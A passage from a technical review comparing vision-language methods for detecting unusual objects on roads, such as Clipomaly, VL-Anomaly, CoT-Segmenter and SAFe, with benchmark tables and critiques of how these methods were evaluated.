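| Source of words | RoadAnomaly, AP | RoadAnomaly, FPR95 | AnomalyTrack (ten public images), AP | AnomalyTrack (ten public images), FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, one word | 84.7% | 14.9% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| RAM, several words | 76.3% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| WordNet dictionary, one word | 76.5% | 27.4% | 93.9% | 4.0% |
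| CaSED dictionary, one word | 71.3% | 35.5% | 95.5% | 9.5% |

Allowing several words helps when an image contains both a donkey and hay, for example, but it can also add a false alarm, such as the puddle next to a fox. Much of the error comes from inaccuracies in the unknown region. When Reichard and colleagues replaced this region with the correct mask on RoadAnomaly, the dictionary with several words reached an IoU of 65.5%, slightly above RAM's 64.5%. They identify the accuracy of CLIP's similarity maps as the method's current limitation.

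### VL-Anomaly: class names as a second opinion

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses class names to reduce false alarms on ordinary background, such as oddly coloured trees. Its detector, VL-Anomaly, extends Mask2Anomaly, a network that proposes masks and classifies them.

VL-Anomaly puts 16 learnable vectors in front of each class name and adjusts them during training to find the prompt that works best. A small added network, the aligner, brings each pixel's features close to the text vector of its class. The loss is the same cross-entropy on cosine similarities that PAnS uses, with text vectors in place of learned prototypes. A similar loss aligns whole masks with the text. CLIP's own weights stay frozen.

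The anomaly score combines three numbers for every known class k:

score = 1 − max_k (0.7 × confidence_k + 0.2 × text_k + 0.1 × image_k)

The confidence comes from the segmentation network. The text term is the similarity between the pixel's aligned features and the class. The image term compares the whole image with the class name, so it is the same at every pixel and can't locate anything.

Suppose the network gives both an odd-looking tree and a deer a confidence of 0.4 for vegetation, and the image term is 0.3 for both. If the text similarity is 0.8 for the tree and 0.2 for the deer, the tree scores 0.53 and the deer 0.65, so the text similarity separates two objects that the network's confidence alone could not.

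He and colleagues set the three weights by hand using several datasets, and acknowledge this as a weakness. They also train on Cityscapes with negative data made from COCO, so the class names supplement pasted objects rather than replace them.

| Test set | AP, Mask2Anomaly | AP, VL-Anomaly | FPR95, Mask2Anomaly | FPR95, VL-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 79.7% | 79.2% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
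| AnomalyTrack | 88.7% | 95.1% | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| ObstacleTrack | 93.3% | 91.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 90.4% | 90.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 46.0% | 69.5% | 4.4% | 8.4% |

The gain on AnomalyTrack may not be real, because the two detectors were probably scored on different images. VL-Anomaly's results probably come from the ten public images, since He and colleagues also report its AUROC, which requires the correct labels. Mask2Anomaly's published AP is for the hundred hidden images. The two detectors have almost the same component F1 on AnomalyTrack, at 48.7% and 48.6%.

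The gain on Fishyscapes Lost & Found is more convincing, because He and colleagues measured it step by step on one set of images. A simple alignment with hand-written prompts raised AP from 46.0% to 60.1%, the aligner raised it to 64.0%, and learnable prompts to 69.7%. Adding the image term left AP about the same. But FPR95 rose from 4.4% to 13.4% with the simple alignment and was still 8.4% in the full version. The text improved the ranking of the most suspicious pixels but made the last few obstacles harder to detect, even though the method was meant to reduce false alarms.

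### Words for possible anomalies

A detector that has only a list of known classes can indicate that something does not fit them, but adding words for unusual things lets it recognise some of those things directly. *VL4AD* (2024) did this with CLIP and a dictionary of concepts more than a year before Clipomaly, which Reichard and colleagues present as the first CLIP-based method of its kind for driving. VL4AD is weak on small obstacles, which the paper attributes to CLIP's image encoder. Learnable prompts did not improve VL4AD, possibly because they overfitted the few Cityscapes classes, so the benefit He and colleagues found from such prompts may depend on the rest of their design.

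Song and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation*, choose the words automatically. They draw 10,000 words at random from WordNet, a database of English words, and keep candidates from the 5% least similar to the known classes. They sort these into 50 groups by distance and learn one prompt for each group. A decoder uses the class names and the learned prompts as queries to find matching regions in the image.

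This selection probably leaves out the words for the most confusing objects. "Rickshaw" is close to "car", so it is unlikely to be among the least similar 5%.

The training images are Cityscapes scenes with COCO objects pasted in. In about half of the training steps, Song and Lee add random noise to the network's features inside the pasted objects to make them more varied. Their introduction presents the noise as an alternative to inserting COCO objects, but their experiments use both.

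The detector reached an AP of 81.6% and an FPR95 of 8.0% on RoadAnomaly. Its AP was 99.0% on Fishyscapes Static but 69.7% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where its FPR95 was 15.0%. Like other detectors trained on COCO objects, it did best on pasted objects of similar kinds. Song and Lee also report 93.9% on AnomalyTrack and 95.3% on ObstacleTrack, but don't say whether they used the public or the hidden images.

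The ablation on Fishyscapes gives limited support for covering many distances. Adding learned prompts raised AP from 92.2% to 99.0%, but a single prompt gave almost all of that gain. Using fifty prompts added only 0.1 points of AP, though it improved IoU from 89.9% to 94.0%.

*Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) takes a more direct approach, adding 150 selected words from COCO-Stuff, a labelled collection of everyday photographs, to the 19 Cityscapes class names. It uses none of that collection's pixel labels. The list still has to cover in advance the objects that may appear. Reichard and colleagues warn that too many words can reduce accuracy on the known classes, which is why Clipomaly chooses a few for each image.

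### Language models that propose what is odd

*CoT-Segmenter* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to choose the text prompts. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, a way of prompting a language model to work through intermediate steps. GPT-4 first describes what is normal in the road scene, then lists things with an unusual appearance, meaning or position, and finally selects the most likely anomalies. It outputs two short prompts, such as "scattered rocks" and "rock". Grounding DINO draws boxes for each prompt, SAM outlines the objects in the boxes, and the resulting masks are combined into one. The system needs no training on street scenes.

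On RoadAnomaly, CoT-Segmenter has an IoU of 91.2% and an F1 of 94.1%. Song and colleagues also selected a harder subset of images with crowded, distant or very large objects, and compared prompts on it:

| Prompt | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 72.4% | 79.9% |
| "OOD object" | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4's direct answer | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| After GPT-4's first step | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| After its first two steps | 48.3% | 58.0% |
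| After all three steps | 83.8% | 89.2% |

The intermediate steps clearly help GPT-4. But using the word "object" alone works nearly twice as well as GPT-4's direct answer, even though the word also applies to ordinary things such as parked cars.

This is partly because Song and colleagues adjusted Grounding DINO's box and text thresholds for each image to maximise accuracy, which requires the correct mask. If a sheep gets a confidence of 0.6 and a parked car 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 removes the car, but the best threshold for the next image might be 0.3. This adjustment isn't possible on the road, where the correct mask isn't available, so the 91.2% is an upper limit. RoadAnomaly also has no images without unusual objects, so it doesn't test whether GPT-4 would falsely report one on an ordinary street.

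The comparison with other detectors is weaker still. The paper lists PEBAL with an IoU of 37.7% and an F1 of 23.2%. F1 cannot be lower than IoU for the same masks, so the two columns probably measure different things. The paper also doesn't report AP or FPR95, which would allow comparison with other papers.

Earlier systems gave the language model a written description instead of the picture. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), an object detector lists the objects it detects in a driving simulator, and a language model judges whether any of them could cause trouble. This worked much better than Mahalanobis distance on the simulator's test. Most mistakes came from the object detector, which often reported objects "on a billboard" in scenes with no billboards.

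Language-guided detection can fail even when the descriptions are accurate. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) turns descriptions into vectors and compares them with those of ordinary scenes. Given correct descriptions, Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, could separate the unusual scenes, but two models 19 and 64 times smaller could not, because the many ordinary items masked the one odd item.

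Language models have an advantage when every part of a scene is familiar. The real driving cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) include a large panel across a road, printed with a realistic image of the road continuing. The paper also mentions trucks carrying traffic lights. The patches of such scenes may all lie close to a known class, so a detector that measures feature distance could miss the anomaly. A language model can use the fact that a traffic light should not be moving down the road.

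### SAFe: feature densities with a text filter

Text can also remove false alarms after another method has scored the image. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP to compare suspicious regions with the 19 class names and suppresses those that match. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to a detector based on normalising flows.

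SAFe uses two frozen encoders trained with DINOv3, a transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. The transformer provides one grid of features and ConvNeXt provides two, one of them coarser. Each grid has its own flow. The flows train without negative data, on Cityscapes patches in which one class covers more than 90% of the area. Few poles cover that much of a patch, so the training patches probably include few examples of thin objects.

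FlowCLAS maps all normal features to one Gaussian cloud. SAFe gives each known class its own cloud, with a learned centre and spread, and also feeds the class into the steps of the mapping. A patch's class is unknown at test time, so SAFe evaluates the density under every class and adds the results, weighted by how common each class is in training:

p(z) = Σ_y P(y) p(z | y)

The class with the largest term in this sum also serves as the patch's label.

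The three flows produce densities on different scales, so SAFe subtracts the median from each map and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so one extreme value hardly affects the scale. SAFe computes these statistics from validation images, not the image being tested, which avoids the problem with PROWL's formula. It then adds the three maps and reverses the sign to get the anomaly score.

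Next, SAFe uses SAM3, a successor to SAM, to outline segments from a regular grid of points. The score s_n of a segment is the average anomaly score inside it. Where segments overlap, SAFe weights their scores by M_n, the strength with which each segment covers the pixel:

score = Σ_n s_n M_n / Σ_n M_n

Suppose a deer's segment has a score of 8 and covers a pixel with a strength of 0.9, while a larger segment of deer and bushes has a score of 2 and covers the same pixel with a strength of 0.3. The pixel's new score is the average weighted by strength, (7.2 + 0.6) / 1.2 = 6.5. This average changes smoothly when a few pixels change, unlike PROWL's majority rule.

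SAM3 also accepts words as prompts. SAFe gives it "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and lowers the score of every pixel in the resulting masks to the minimum in the image. Cars and people are not on this list, so their scores depend on the flows.

The filter can make the detector miss a real danger. If SAM3 includes a flat piece of debris in its road mask, the debris gets the lowest score in the image, however unusual its features are. A tree that has fallen across the road would probably be missed in the same way, because it is vegetation.

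Prompt wording also matters. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM3 responded to bare class names but returned no masks when "a photo of a" preceded them. According to the model card in *SAM 3* (2025), the network does not support complex text queries, so a developer can't just ask it to find anything that does not belong on a road.

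Delić and colleagues tested the parts of SAFe on RoadAnomaly and the validation images of both Fishyscapes sets. Averaged over the three, the results were:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| One flow on the transformer | 77.5% | 3.4% |
| Three flows on both encoders | 82.5% | 3.4% |
| With averaging over segments | 89.8% | 4.8% |
| With text filter as well | 91.5% | 5.6% |

Language added the least, 1.7 points of AP, while the segments added 7.3. Class information in the flows raised AP from 58.0% to 68.7% with a single flow on ConvNeXt. The encoder's training had an even larger effect. ConvNeXt reached 68.7% AP with DINOv3 features, but 51.9% with features from ordinary training on ImageNet labels.

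Delić and colleagues also applied the segments and the text filter to other detectors:

| Detector | Added steps | RoadAnomaly, AP | RoadAnomaly, FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | None | 89.7% | 7.6% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| SAFe | Segments | 92.7% | 7.7% | 77.2% | 6.7% |
| SAFe | Segments and text | 93.7% | 5.8% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
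| PixOOD | None | 66.4% | 27.9% | 40.6% | 8.9% |
| PixOOD | Segments | 72.3% | 25.1% | 66.5% | 13.0% |
| PixOOD | Segments and text | 77.8% | 14.9% | 73.1% | 5.2% |
| UNO | None | 88.5% | 7.4% | 81.8% | 1.3% |
| UNO | Segments | 88.1% | 9.1% | 88.7% | 2.7% |
| UNO | Segments and text | 88.6% | 7.6% | 89.1% | 1.1% |

The text filter helps PixOOD most, which fits that detector's many false alarms beside the road. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, however, it raises SAFe's FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. SAM3 may have included parts of some obstacles in its road masks. If the filter erased 3% of the OOD pixels, for example, the detector would have to catch 95 of every 97 remaining OOD pixels to reach 95% recall, which requires a lower threshold. Delić and colleagues consider the higher AP worth the higher FPR95, but a developer who cares most about missed obstacles might disagree.

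The table also helps explain PixOOD's puzzling published results. It gives PixOOD an AP of 66.4% on RoadAnomaly, which is 30 points below the value that Hölle and colleagues list and close to PixOOD's 68.9% on AnomalyTrack. If the lower value is right, the higher one was an error or came from a different setup, and PixOOD did not do unusually badly on AnomalyTrack.

SAFe does best on obstacles in the road. On ObstacleTrack, its AP of 95.5% and FPR95 of 0.04% are the best in its published comparison, where VL4AD has 78.7% and 0.6%. It is less accurate on full street scenes from ISSU, a newer road dataset. When trained on Cityscapes and tested on ISSU's still images, SAFe has a lower AP than RbA (32.1% against 56.4%) but also a much lower FPR95 (16.9% against 80.7%). It labels the known classes less accurately than UNO, with a mean IoU of 52.7% against 68.1%.

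Processing a two-megapixel image takes 7.7 seconds on a workstation graphics card, and SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that. A car at 50 km/h would travel 107 metres in that time.

### Words and features on the same images

The next table includes only AnomalyTrack results from the hidden test, so it omits results from VL-Anomaly and from Song and Lee. "Known names" means the detector compares image features with the names of known classes.

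| Detector | Use of language | Negative data | RoadAnomaly, AP | RoadAnomaly, FPR95 | AnomalyTrack, AP | AnomalyTrack, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | Text filter | No | 93.7% | 5.8% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| FlowCLAS | None | Yes | 93.0% | 3.3% | 94.3% | 6.6% |
| SAFe, flows only | None | No | 89.7% | 7.6% | – | – |
| cDNP | None | No | 85.6% | 9.8% | 88.9% | 11.4% |
| Clipomaly with RAM | Known names, new word | No | 84.7% | 14.9% | 92.2% | 8.8% |
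| Song and Lee | Known names, possible anomalies | Yes | 81.6% | 8.0% | – | – |
| VL-Anomaly | Known names | Yes | 79.2% | 12.9% | – | – |
| Clipomaly with WordNet | Known names, new word | No | 76.5% | 27.4% | – | – |

Reichard and colleagues claim that Clipomaly has the best AP on RoadAnomaly among detectors without OOD data, but their table omits cDNP. Galesso and colleagues had already reported 85.6% for cDNP, slightly above Clipomaly's 84.7%, and a clearly lower FPR95. On AnomalyTrack, Clipomaly leads cDNP by three points of AP, so neither words nor stored features have a consistent advantage. Clipomaly and cDNP are the fairest comparison in this report's table, since both use transformers of the same size, train on Cityscapes labels and use no negative data.

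FlowCLAS does better than Clipomaly on AnomalyTrack, with an AP of 94.33% against 92.23% and an FPR95 of 6.58% against 8.78%. Part of that lead may come from FlowCLAS's pasted COCO objects. SAFe's flows reach 89.7% on RoadAnomaly without using words or negatives, five points above Clipomaly, though with a larger and newer encoder. So far, the names of the known classes have not proved to be a better description of normal streets than image features.

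### What AP and FPR95 leave out

Clipomaly can name an unusual object, such as a "deer", while cDNP can only report that something is unusual. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* argues that flagging an object as unknown is often not enough for safe decisions, and that a car needs to tell animals, debris and uncommon vehicles apart. Reichard and colleagues labelled RoadAnomaly's objects by hand and used a language model to measure how closely Clipomaly's words matched those labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, words from RAM scored 0.69, those from the CaSED dictionary 0.50 and those from WordNet 0.44. The scoring is sometimes harsh, since "Indian elephant" loses points when the label is "elephant".

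They also argue that a false alarm matters less if the pixels get a sensible name. This is true if the planning software uses the name and the name is right. For example, the car need not stop for a false alarm correctly labelled "puddle", but it might stop for a shadow wrongly labelled "dog".

SAFe groups unusual objects by the similarity of their features but does not name them. On PANIC, another road test set, its groups were purer than those of the best competing method, with a homogeneity of 92.4% against 78.3%. However, SAFe more often split one kind of object across several groups.

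A class list made of words is also easier to edit. To treat cars on a fenced railway as unusual, a developer could delete "car" from Clipomaly's list, and adding a class takes one word instead of the example masks that PROWL needs. However, Clipomaly's CLIP has adapted to European streets, and nobody has reported how well it performs on a railway. Using SAFe there would also require replacing its five background words and retraining its flows.

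Some dangerous objects, such as a burnt and twisted piece of a lorry's load, have no obvious name. A feature detector can find one as long as the object's patches differ from normal ones. Clipomaly needs a candidate word that matches those patches better than "road" or "car" does, and without one it labels the object as a known class. CoT-Segmenter could fall back on the prompt "object", but this works only with a threshold that happens to exclude ordinary traffic.

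The usual test sets do little to expose this weakness. Half of RoadAnomaly's 60 images show animals, which are common in photographs and have familiar names. CLIP was almost certainly trained on many captioned images of horses and sheep, so for CLIP they are unknown only because they are missing from the list of 19 classes. DINOv3 was probably trained on images of them too, but without their names. A fairer test would use objects that rarely appear in captions, or damaged objects that people describe in many different ways, and report their scores separately from those of animals.

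The detectors differ in speed and computation as much as in accuracy. VL-Anomaly processes 6.7 images per second on a desktop graphics card, compared with 8.3 for the same network without text. Song and Lee estimate that their detector needs 421 billion operations per image, compared with 2,259 billion for S2M and 258 billion for Mask2Anomaly. Clipomaly gets its best results on RoadAnomaly with RAM, but Reichard and colleagues think RAM may need too much computation for a car. Using the dictionary they suggest instead nearly doubles the FPR95 on RoadAnomaly.
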